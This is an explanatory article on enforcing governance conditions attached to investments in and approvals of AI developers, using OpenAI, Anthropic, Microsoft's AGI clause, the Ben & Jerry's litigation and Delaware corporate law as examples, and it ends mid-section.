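# Enforcing governance conditions attached to AI investments and approvals

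## What a governance condition is and when it can be won

A governance condition is a promise that an artificial intelligence (AI) developer makes about how it will be controlled or managed, in return for money or official approval. An investor might invest only if it can choose a director. A state attorney general, who supervises charities, might let a nonprofit reorganize its business only if a safety committee keeps the power to halt a product release. The best-known cases concern OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both have unusual structures that limit what investors can decide, yet both have raised very large sums from them.

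A governance condition differs from a voluntary pledge because the company accepts it in exchange for something, such as an investment or an approval. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Nobody had withheld anything to get that promise, and nobody gained a contractual right to enforce it. Three weeks earlier, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had concluded from the company's share-offering document that Anthropic would slow down only alongside the rest of the industry. The two accounts could both be right, but no outsider can hold Anthropic to either.

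A pledge can still have legal consequences, because a listed company that misleads its shareholders about its safety practices may face a claim for securities fraud. Such a claim would compensate shareholders for the misstatement, but it would not oblige Anthropic to slow a training run.

A governance condition binds only the developer that accepted it, whereas a statute binds developers whether or not they agree to its terms. The US Securities Act of 1933 obliged Anthropic to register its share offering, and a law on AI safety would likewise bind every developer, including those over which no investor or official has leverage. But a condition can be more detailed than anything a legislature would enact. Under OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, for example, the head of one safety committee must sit on the nonprofit's board and may not sit on the company's, according to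 Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

### Four instruments

A covenant is a promise in a contract to do or not do something. The developer makes it to an investor or lender, usually in the investment or loan agreement. If the developer breaks the promise, the investor or lender can sue under contract law for damages or, less often, for a court order requiring the developer to keep the promise. Outsiders can enforce a covenant only if the contract gives them that right.

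An appointment right lets its holder choose or remove company directors. The company grants it by contract or by creating a special class of shares in its charter, the founding document it files with the state. The holder votes its shares or gives notice, and its candidate becomes a director under corporate law. A court gets involved only if the company refuses to recognize the choice. The right doesn't guarantee any particular board decision, because directors owe their duties to the company and may disagree with whoever appointed them.

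A charitable trust obligation requires an organization to use charitable assets only for the purpose for which it received or holds them. Donors create the obligation by giving for a stated purpose, and founders create it by writing the purpose into a nonprofit's articles. State law makes the obligation binding, and the attorney general ordinarily sues to enforce it. It is not strictly a governance condition, because it exists without any bargain, but an attorney general who could sue to stop a transaction can agree not to sue in exchange for governance conditions. California's attorney general did this with OpenAI in a memorandum of 27 October 2025.

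A consent decree settles a case that a public authority has brought or is about to bring. The company agrees to the terms and a judge enters them as a court order, so a breach can lead to contempt proceedings. Agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission also use consent orders, which they issue themselves under their own statutes. If a company breaches a consent order, the agency generally has to go to court to seek a financial penalty.

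### Three tests, and a bakery

Suppose a bank lends a bakery $1.4 million, and the bakery promises to keep its debt below three times its yearly earnings. The bakery earns $500,000, so the limit is $1.5 million and the loan is within it. If earnings then fall to $400,000, the limit drops to $1.2 million and the bakery is in breach, although it has not missed a payment.

Whether that promise is worth anything depends on three things: standing, monitoring and renegotiation. Standing is the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. The bank has it, but the bakery's staff do not, though they may care more than the bank does about whether the business survives. Monitoring is how anyone finds out that the promise has been broken. The loan agreement requires the bakery to send in its accounts every quarter, so the bank learns of the breach within months, and checking takes a minute's arithmetic.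 Renegotiation concerns who can loosen the promise and on what terms. The bank and the bakery can agree the next morning to raise the ceiling to four times earnings, perhaps for a fee, without anyone else's consent.

The bakery's covenant is close to the best case, and most promises about how an AI developer runs itself do worse on each count. A breach would mostly hurt members of the public, who did not sign the agreement. Compliance with a promise to give safety due weight can't be checked against a number. An investor whose stake gains value when the developer releases products sooner may willingly waive a condition that delays them. The bank can also demand its money back, which a shareholder usually cannot do.

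Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI show how an investor can trade away a covenant. Microsoft, an early investor, had long-standing contractual restrictions on how OpenAI raised capital. In October 2025 the two companies lifted them as part of a wider deal in which Microsoft received a 27% stake and kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, as Fortune (2025) reported. The restrictions protected Microsoft's commercial position and had little to do with safety, but Microsoft could have traded away a safety covenant just as easily. The deal also provides some useful monitoring, because an independent panel must verify whether a model qualifies as artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most kinds of work). Microsoft's access extends to models that qualify.

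### The White House accord as a contrast

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies pledged to monitor what their models can do, especially where it creates cyber, biological or chemical risks, and to stop the models from breaking into other systems. At each company, an internal team is to check these controls, and then an outside auditor or evaluator is to check them again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes the signatories as adding that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

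A careful investor might ask for much the same list. But Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that the accord is not legally enforceable, so nobody has standing to sue on it. Trump called it "morally binding". Monitoring stays largely inside each company, because the auditor reports to the company's own board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. A signatory that changes its mind can stop complying without renegotiating.

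The government does not appear to have traded anything for the signatures either. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting and did not sign. Not signing would have been riskier if the government had been withholding an approval that Microsoft needed.

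The accord could still help someone drafting a real condition. An investor can copy its promise of an outside auditor into a share purchase agreement and add a right to receive the auditor's report. The promise then becomes a covenant that the investor can sue to enforce, and the report gives the investor a way to find out about a breach. A developer that has already made the promise publicly will also find it awkward to argue that the term is unreasonable.

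### How OpenAI and Anthropic are set up

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 created a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit controlled, to help pay for its growth. The subsidiary capped its investors' profits. Anything above 100 times the value of their original holding would have gone to the nonprofit, according to Transformer.

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI announced a recapitalization that replaced those limited rights with ordinary shares. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, at closing the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also holds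 a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

Those percentages are now out of date. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) closed a $122 billion funding round at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If all of that money bought new shares and the Foundation bought none, its 26% stake would have shrunk to about 22%. The Foundation's control does not depend on the size of its stake, because its Class N stock carries separate voting rights that let it appoint every director of OpenAI Group and replace them at any time. A more practical worry is that the two boards had nearly the same members. Under the October 2025 plan, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board, and OpenAI undertook to move one of those seven off the Group's board within a year.

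Anthropic is also a PBC but has no nonprofit parent, so attorneys general have no obvious equivalent there to the power that charity law gives them over OpenAI. Anthropic's counterpart to the Foundation is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and which holds special shares that let it elect a majority of the directors. Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it created those shares by amending its charter at the close of an earlier funding round. By its own account, it also designed the trust, so the trust is a legally binding limit that the company placed on itself. A later investor can still make keeping the trust a condition of investing.

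Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering at $83 a share that raised $81.3 billion. The trust elects four of the seven directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Public shareholders therefore cannot outvote the trust or the founders' company, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) notes. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and the employees, who have a limited vote of their own, can together overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust's board majority is less secure than its four seats suggest.

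OpenAI has not gone public. In September it ruled out a 2026 offering, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026), and by 1 December the expected date had moved to the first half of 2027.

### Why leverage peaks before the deal closes

Leverage is the money, consent, or decision not to sue that the party asking for a condition can still withhold. It usually peaks just before that party pays the money or grants the approval. For example, suppose a deal is worth $10 billion to a developer. Early in the talks, other investors are interested and the developer's best alternative is worth $9 billion, so it will accept conditions that cost it up to $1 billion, the difference between the two. A few weeks before closing, the other investors have gone elsewhere and starting again would take months. The alternative is now worth perhaps $6 billion,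 so the developer would accept conditions that cost up to $4 billion.

Once the deal closes, the developer has its $10 billion and the other side can threaten only a penalty. If the penalty for a breach is $2 billion and the chance that somebody detects the breach and enforces the promise is one in five, the expected cost of breaking it is $400 million. A condition that costs $1 billion to keep was an easy concession in the final weeks before closing, but a developer that counted only money would now break it. Standing and monitoring matter because they raise the chance of detection and enforcement. A developer that would rather not break its promise can try to buy its way out, which is why renegotiation matters too.

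The numbers are invented, and the argument is weak where it assumes that the party asking for the condition is willing to walk away. An investor who has spent months on a deal and announced it to its own backers may want to close as badly as the developer does. An attorney general can refuse more easily, since the office loses no profit if the transaction fails. Reputation also gives a developer some reason to comply after closing, especially if it will soon need money again.

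OpenAI's recapitalization fits the pattern. Before settling the plan, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, a decision it said it made after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Talks with the two offices lasted nearly a year, and OpenAI "made several changes as a result", its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). This is the company's own account and it doesn't list the changes, so it is hard to say how much the officials won that OpenAI would not have offered anyway. Five months after the recapitalization, OpenAI closed its $122 billion round. If the attorneys general had still been deciding whether to object, they could have cast doubt on a structure OpenAI wanted for raising capital while investors were making up their minds. But they had already decided not to object, and could only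 enforce the conditions they had obtained.

Leverage can come back when a developer needs something else. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI is raising money again and has cut its target from $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, because investors showed less interest than it expected. An investor who wants a governance condition from OpenAI is probably in a stronger position now than in March.

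Governance conditions are harder to win from Anthropic. People who buy shares in a public offering cannot negotiate the terms in the prospectus. The six companies that invested a further $26 billion privately, including Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, had room to negotiate, but they may well have cared more about selling chips and computing capacity than about the board. According to The Tech Portal's account of its filings, Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the offering, and $69.8 billion of purchase and lease commitments due within a year. No single financier can put much pressure on it soon. But its total commitments come to about $895 billion, so it will have to raise money again unless revenue grows very fast.

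## Writing a condition into an investment contract

An investor with enough leverage to win a governance condition still has to turn it into terms that a court will enforce. Suppose an investor is about to invest $500 million in an AI developer for 1% of its shares. The investor wants an outside evaluator to test each new model before release, and the developer agrees in principle. Their lawyers have to settle what the developer must do, who can sue if it doesn't, how anyone will find out about a breach, what happens after one, and who can change the clause later.

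### Drafting the clause

An investment contract could forbid the developer to release any model trained with more than a stated amount of computing power until a named evaluator has had the model for 30 days and delivered a written report. Anyone with the documents can check whether the developer complied, whereas a promise to "take safety seriously before release" gives a judge almost nothing to measure. Lawyers call this kind of clause a negative covenant, meaning a promise not to do something. Courts find negative covenants easier to enforce than promises to do something well, because a judge can order a company to hold back a product without supervising its research.

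The parties need to draft the definitions as carefully as the promise itself. For example, they need to settle whether giving an untested model to 200 business customers as a "preview" counts as releasing it. They also have to agree who decides whether a model is above the threshold. If the developer decides alone, it can avoid an inconvenient test by deciding that the model is below the threshold.

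The investor can sue because it is a party to the contract. In a funding round with many investors, though, the agreement may let them act only through a majority, so an investor that cares about testing should ask for the right to sue on its own.

The investor also needs information rights, because without them it might learn from a newspaper that the developer had released an untested model. The developer could promise to send the investor the evaluator's report the day it arrives, to have a senior officer certify compliance every quarter, and to disclose any breach within five days. Some investors also obtain a board observer, who attends board meetings without a vote.

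The remedy is harder to get right. Contract damages compensate claimants for their losses, and a shareholder may lose nothing when a developer skips a safety test. Suppose an investor pays $500 million for 1% of a developer worth $50 billion. If the developer then releases early and its value rises to $55 billion, the investor's stake is worth $550 million. The investor has no loss for a court to compensate, even if the release put the public in serious danger.

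An injunction, here a court order to stop the release, would suit the investor better. To get one, the investor usually has to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not put right. Contracts often state that any breach would cause such harm. That statement helps, but judges don't have to accept it.

The investor could instead ask for a put right, which would let it make the developer buy back its shares at a set price. In this example, a price of $500 million would be useless because the shares are worth $550 million. At $750 million, the developer would pay $200 million more than the shares are worth. But courts won't enforce a sum that punishes a breach instead of estimating the harm, so the lawyers would need a good justification for the premium. Corporate law also restricts buybacks by a company that is short of money. An investor that pays in stages can withhold the next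 payment instead, which is simpler.

Funding agreements commonly let a majority of the investors amend or waive a covenant on behalf of the rest, so an investor with 1% could lose its testing clause in a vote. It can guard against this by requiring its own written consent to any change or waiver of the clause. But if it later changes its mind about testing, nothing in the contract stops it from consenting.

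### Why outsiders usually cannot sue

Courts generally let only the parties to a contract enforce it, because they are the ones who bargained for its promises. Without that rule, a developer that promised one investor it would run a safety test could face lawsuits from millions of users.

American law lets an outsider enforce a contract as a third-party beneficiary if the parties intended to give the outsider that right. An outsider who would merely gain from the contract doesn't qualify. If a city hires a builder to put up a bridge, nearby shops can't sue the builder for finishing late, even though they will do better once the bridge opens.

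Many commercial contracts exclude such claims in advance. Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's under an *Agreement and Plan of Merger* (2000) that has a section headed "No Third-Party Beneficiaries", and its *Agreement and Plan of Merger* (2000) with the food company Bestfoods, two months later, uses the same words in a section heading. Lawyers copy this language from deal to deal, so anyone who wants an outsider to be able to enforce a covenant has to notice it and write in an exception.

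For the testing clause, the outsider might be a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The contract should name the nonprofit and state that it may sue in its own name. The nonprofit will also need copies of the evaluator's reports and money for lawyers, since a company worth $50 billion won't fear a lawsuit from a nonprofit that has no legal budget. The contract should forbid changes to the clause without the nonprofit's consent. Otherwise, under the usual American rule, the parties can cancel the nonprofit's rights until it relies on the promise, sues on it or agrees to it at their request.

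### When the buyer ends up owning the other party

In an acquisition, the buyer may make its promise to the company it is about to own. Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014 and reportedly promised to set up an ethics board as part of the deal. Neither company published the terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the promise was a covenant or to whom Google owed it. If Google owed it only to DeepMind, after the purchase Google controlled the only party that could enforce it. DeepMind's founders might have had a claim if Google had made the promise to them personally as sellers, but the public almost certainly had none.

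The Ben & Jerry's case is much better documented. In April 2000, Unilever agreed to pay $326 million for the ice cream company, which was also known for political campaigning. *Unilever's Ben & Jerry's Buyout Keeps Activism Intact* (Clark, 2000) reported that the deal provided for an independent board. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the plaintiffs' brief in the current lawsuit, describes the terms. Section 6.14 of the merger agreement gave the board "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. The board could block the chief executive's decisions on new products, marketing and the use of the trademark. The independent directors chose their own successors, and Unilever promised not to remove any of them unless a majority of them requested it in writing. The brief also quotes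 Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, on how long the board would last: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

By the plaintiffs' account, the arrangement worked for about two decades. The board kept a Vermont factory open and resisted cheaper ingredients. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the West Bank, after the board had voted to end sales in Israeli settlements there. Unilever responded in June 2022 by arranging for a local distributor to keep selling it there. Fortune (2022) reported that the board voted 5–2 to sue, with Unilever's two appointees opposed. In its *Complaint in Ben Jerrys Homemade Inc. v. Conopco Inc* (2022), filed against Unilever's American subsidiary, Ben & Jerry's asked for an injunction, saying that Unilever had acted without the board's consent. Judge Andrew Carter refused one that August because the company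 had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, Just Food reported.

The two sides settled in December 2022. Unilever agreed to respect the board's responsibilities and to pay for several charitable projects, including $2 million a year for at least ten years to a group that supports Palestinian farmers. In November 2024 the independent directors sued again. They accused Unilever of blocking statements about Gaza and later added complaints about a post mentioning Donald Trump and about the removal of the chief executive, Dave Stever. Unilever denied censoring Ben & Jerry's and said Stever had resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

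While that case was running, Unilever spun off its ice-cream business as Magnum. Within days, in December 2025, Magnum introduced new rules on who could serve as a director, including a nine-year term limit that counted years already served. By late January six of the eight directors had gone, and the two who remained had links to Magnum and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). The plaintiffs said the rules amounted to removing the directors. Magnum said the changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement", according to Marrow's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity that the ice-cream company funds, joined the lawsuit after Magnum stopped paying it.

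Much of the case depended on whether the independent directors could sue. The board was not a party to the merger agreement, but Ben & Jerry's was, so the directors sued in the company's name. According to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026), the defendants replied that the board lacked standing to bring many of its claims. They argued that only Unilever or the chief executive it appointed could sue on the company's behalf. The plaintiffs answered that enforcement would then require a lawsuit against Unilever by Unilever itself or by an executive it could replace, and that a promise is meaningless if only the company that made it can enforce it. They also argued that a board with "primary responsibility" for the mission must have the power to defend it in court.

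Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed most of the claims against the defendants on 21 August 2026, seven in full and an eighth in part. He acknowledged a tension between the board's authority and the limits on its power to sue. But he wrote that the agreement gave a complete list of the board's powers and that "they do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's", according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026).

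The two surviving disputes are the former directors' challenge to the new eligibility rules and their claims over missed payments under the 2022 settlement. Claims Journal reported that the directors may bring the payment claims on their own behalf, and that the defendants had agreed to let those claims proceed for now. The directors were parties to the settlement alongside the company, which is probably why they could sue on their own behalf.

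The plaintiffs have a strong point about the bargain, because if Castel's reading is right, Unilever gave the board wide authority and almost no means of defending it against an owner who no longer wanted to respect it. But someone drafting a new agreement should assume that a court will read it as strictly as Castel read this one. The drafter can make the directors parties to the agreement, or expressly give the board the power to sue in the company's name, with lawyers the directors choose and the company pays for.

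### Microsoft, OpenAI and the AGI clause

Microsoft and OpenAI stayed separate companies, and each could have sued the other, but they dropped the most unusual term in their agreements because both came to want other things more.

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The clause limited the investor rather than the developer, as the testing covenant does, but it arguably also had a public purpose. It would have left the most powerful systems under the control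 of a nonprofit that had promised to use them for everyone's benefit.

The definition in the charter was too vague for a contract worth billions. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion, according to documents that The Information reported on and Willison quotes. Unlike the bakery's debt limit, this test required a forecast, because it depended on whether the systems had the *ability* to generate the profits. The new definition also changed the clause's purpose, since Microsoft would keep its access until OpenAI's technology was valuable enough to pay the early investors in full.

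OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025), and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare AGI too early. Such a power is useful in negotiations even if it is never used. OpenAI could threaten to end the rights Microsoft had built many of its products on, and Microsoft would have had to argue in court over the meaning of a term that nobody had ever applied.

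The October 2025 agreement removed most of that threat. The independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft would keep its access to models and products through 2032 either way. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would still end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI also committed to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft supported the recapitalization and gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. OpenAI gained permission to develop some products with other companies and to release some models for anyone to download.

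The panel didn't matter for long. In February 2026 the companies announced that the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged, but by then Amazon was planning to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud. Microsoft considered suing for breach of contract, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). Microsoft never sued (Directions on Microsoft, 2026), and the companies renegotiated. The table compares the October terms with those that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April.

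| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, with a cap on the total |
| Microsoft's revenue share to OpenAI | 20% of certain sales | None |
| OpenAI's choice of cloud | Azure only for some products | Any cloud, but normally Azure first |

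OpenAI gained the freedom to sell through Microsoft's competitors and a cap on its payments. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own sales and no longer risked losing access or income because of AGI. "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," a person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times. OpenAI's payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. None of the terms announced in April depends on AGI, so the panel appears to have nothing left to decide.

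It's hard to say how much the public lost, because OpenAI might never have invoked the clause and the profit-based definition had already weakened it. But the two companies gave up any protection it offered the public while settling a dispute about cloud computing, and nobody else had the right to object.

### Conditions that pushed the other way

Other investors used contracts to *remove* limits on how OpenAI was governed. In 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that reportedly let investors treat the money as repayable debt if the company failed to restructure. The investors wanted to end the cap on their profits. In 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank obtained the right to reduce its investment if OpenAI didn't restructure in time.

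A developer can survive a lawsuit over a broken covenant more easily than the sudden loss of money it has already planned to spend. By autumn 2025 OpenAI stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it hadn't converted by New Year's Eve, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. It also needed Microsoft's approval to convert, so another investor's deadline gave Microsoft more bargaining power, which it seems to have used to win the expert panel and longer access to OpenAI's technology.

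These conditions were well drafted. It would be easy to tell whether OpenAI had restructured by the deadline, and the investors would not need to prove a loss or get an injunction. The investors also had a strong incentive to use their rights, because the change they demanded would make their shares more valuable.

A safety-minded investor could copy the mechanism by committing $500 million but keeping the right to withhold $200 million unless the developer has hired an outside evaluator by a certain date. Enforcing the condition could reduce the investor's own return, though, so the developer may doubt that the investor would do it. The threat would be more believable if the condition applied automatically, so that the $200 million fell due only if the evaluator confirmed its appointment.

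### How much protection a covenant gives

The case for covenants is that they can be very specific, the investor doesn't have to wait for an official to act, and a breach can cost the developer a lot of money. How quickly an investor can enforce one depends on the remedy. An investor can withhold a payment in a day, but courts take longer. In 2022, a court took about seven weeks to rule on Ben & Jerry's request for an injunction, and the second lawsuit had been running for about 21 months when Castel ruled that the directors could not bring most of their claims. An AI developer could release several generations of models in that time.

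The main objection to a contractual condition is that the parties can release each other from it, and they often have good commercial reasons to do so. The OpenAI and Microsoft agreements changed substantially twice in six months. Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's subsidiaries restated their merger agreement on 5 July 2000, less than three months after its original date, to change the section on a fund for social ventures. Ben Cohen (2022) gave the court a copy of the restated agreement in *Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits*.

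A clause that nobody could change would also cause problems. The computing threshold in the testing clause might soon cover every minor product, or miss a dangerous model trained with less computing power. The evaluator might close, or start charging ten times as much. People inside the company who would otherwise defend the covenant will also stop doing so once it no longer makes sense.

So it makes sense to divide the power to amend. The investor and the developer could replace the evaluator with another from an agreed list on their own. They would need the written consent of the nonprofit named as a third-party beneficiary to raise the threshold or drop the test. The developer will probably resist giving an outsider a veto, and other investors may fear that the nonprofit could hold up an emergency financing. The parties can address much of that concern by confining the veto to the testing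 clause and treating silence as consent after 30 days.

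## Holding a right to appoint directors

A covenant protects an investor only against problems its lawyers anticipated. An investor worried about decisions it can't foresee may prefer to choose some of the people who will make them. Suppose the investor with $500 million and 1% of the shares asks for influence over the board instead of a testing clause. The developer could offer it a contractual right to nominate a director, a special class of shares that elects one, or an observer seat.

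### Nominations, special shares and observers

A nomination right is a promise that the company will put the investor's candidate forward for election, but the shareholders still have to elect them. In a private company, the main shareholders usually sign an agreement to vote for each other's candidates, and the investor can sue any of them that breaks it. A listed company can't bind its public shareholders this way, so the candidate could lose. Like any other covenant, the right lasts only as long as both parties want it, and many agreements end it automatically when the investor's stake falls below a stated size or the company goes public.

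A company can instead put the right in its charter by creating a class of shares whose holder alone elects one or more directors. If the company refuses to recognize the holder's choice, the holder can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specializes in company disputes, to declare who the directors are. Section 225 of the state's corporation law lets any shareholder or director bring this claim, but not a member of the public who owns no shares. The court hears such cases quickly because a company can't do much while two groups claim to be its board.

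The company has to amend its charter to remove the right. The board must propose the amendment, and holders of a majority of the voting shares must approve it. Delaware law also gives a class of shares its own vote on an amendment that would harm its special rights, so a holder that owns the whole class can normally block the change alone. A merger can get around that protection because Delaware courts treat it as a different transaction from a charter amendment. The company might merge into a new one whose charter leaves out the special shares, so a careful drafter also requires the holder's consent to such a merger.

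An observer usually receives the board's papers but has no vote. If the company shuts the observer out of a meeting, the investor can sue, though it would struggle to prove that the exclusion cost it money. Most agreements let the board exclude the observer when it takes legal advice or discusses a conflict of interest between the company and the investor. A board that wanted to discuss the investor's safety concerns in private could probably find a reason to exclude the observer. The company and the investor can also agree to end the observer right without a shareholder vote.

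### Whom an appointed director serves

Delaware directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders as a whole, whoever chose them, so an investor that appoints a director can't treat that director as its delegate. This rule protects the other shareholders. Suppose a computer chip seller owns 1% of a developer, and the director it appointed follows its instructions to have the developer buy its chips at twice the market price. The other shareholders would bear 99% of the cost.

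The Delaware Supreme Court applied the rule strictly in *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983). Signal owned just over half of UOP and wanted to buy the rest. Two UOP directors who also sat on Signal's board used UOP's information to prepare a study for Signal, in which they concluded that buying the shares at any price up to $24 would be a good investment. They didn't show the study to UOP's other directors, and Signal paid $21 a share. The court held that the two men had breached their duty to UOP, and that sitting on both boards did not reduce their duty to either company.

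An investor with the right to appoint a director can choose someone who already cares about safety, but it can't tell her how to vote. She can argue that a dangerous release would harm the company, and in a public benefit corporation she can also appeal to its public purpose. If she decides that the release should go ahead, the investor can only look for a replacement. On a board of seven, she will also lose any vote in which the other six disagree with her. She may not be free to tell the investor what she has learned, so the contract should specify which confidential information she can share.

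### How far a contract can limit a Delaware board

Because a single director can do little, investors often also ask for consent rights, which are promises that the board won't take certain steps without the investor's permission. Until recently it was unclear how many of these promises a Delaware company could make by contract, because Section 141(a) of the state's corporation law puts the board in charge of the company's business unless the law or the charter provides otherwise.

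A dispute at the investment bank Moelis & Company tested this rule. Akin's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery in Moelis Stockholder-Agreement Dispute* (2026) explains that in 2014 the bank signed an agreement requiring its board to get the consent of its founder, Ken Moelis, before taking various actions. A pension fund that owned shares in the bank sued, and in February 2024 the Court of Chancery held that the consent rights were invalid because they left the board unable to manage the company without the founder's permission. The court also struck down some of the terms on board membership but left in place his basic right to nominate candidates.

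The bank's main mistake was putting the provisions in a contract instead of its charter. According to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026), the court recognized that the same provisions would have been valid in the charter. The difference matters because shareholders vote on charter amendments and anyone can read the charter, whereas a board can sign a contract on its own.

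Delaware's legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18) to the corporation law. The section lets a company promise current or future shareholders that it won't take certain actions, or will take them only with a named person's consent. The company must receive something in return. Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision* describes the main limit, which is that a company can make such a promise only if its charter could lawfully contain the same term and the promise breaks no other mandatory rule. For example, a contract still can't excuse directors from their duty of loyalty, because a charter can't either.

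The section is useful for the testing clause because the investor, as a shareholder, can contract for a rule that the developer won't release a model without the nonprofit evaluator's consent. The developer could no longer escape the promise just by arguing that it took a decision away from its board.

*Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026) reports that the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the *Moelis* ruling on 20 January 2026 because the pension fund had sued too late. The lower court had treated the terms as void, meaning they never had any effect and a shareholder could challenge them at any time. The Supreme Court held that they were at most voidable, so they stood unless somebody challenged them promptly, and the time to sue had started running in 2014. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s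 Ruling in Moelis* (2026) points out that the court didn't decide whether the terms were valid. It also didn't interpret section 122(18), which doesn't apply to lawsuits already pending when it took effect.

Someone drafting a consent right today can rely on the section, but the courts in *Moelis* have not decided how far it reaches. The charter is still the safer place for a very important condition, if the developer's shareholders will approve putting it there. OpenAI Group and Anthropic, both Delaware companies, put their most important appointment rights in their charters.

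### OpenAI's Class N stock

The OpenAI Foundation's Class N stock gives it power over every seat on OpenAI Group's board and a set of consent rights. Paragraph 2 of the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI gives the Foundation's board "the sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. The same sentence gives it "the power and authority" to remove them, without the word "sole". Delaware's attorney general secured a commitment with the same difference in wording, according to Delaware News (2025). Transformer mistakenly reported both powers as sole.

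A right to appoint directors doesn't necessarily stop other shareholders from removing them. The *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of campaigners that includes a former OpenAI employee, cites a provision in OpenAI Group's charter that lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote. The other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Under Delaware's default rule, when one class elects a director, only that class can remove the director without cause. The charter therefore seems to give ordinary shareholders a power they would not otherwise have had.

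Investors' power to remove directors would be hard to use at present. If each share carries one vote and removal requires two-thirds of all shares, then at the recapitalization, when the Foundation held 26%, removing a director it supported would have required the votes of 90% of the other shares. Microsoft alone could have blocked the removal by withholding its votes. If the Foundation's stake has since fallen to about 22%, removal would now require about 86% of the other shares. The Foundation would also choose the replacement, so investors couldn't use the power to install their own candidate. But a director who expected to lose her seat for delaying a profitable release might be less willing to delay it.

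Paragraph 7 of the memorandum adds six matters on which OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's prior written approval.

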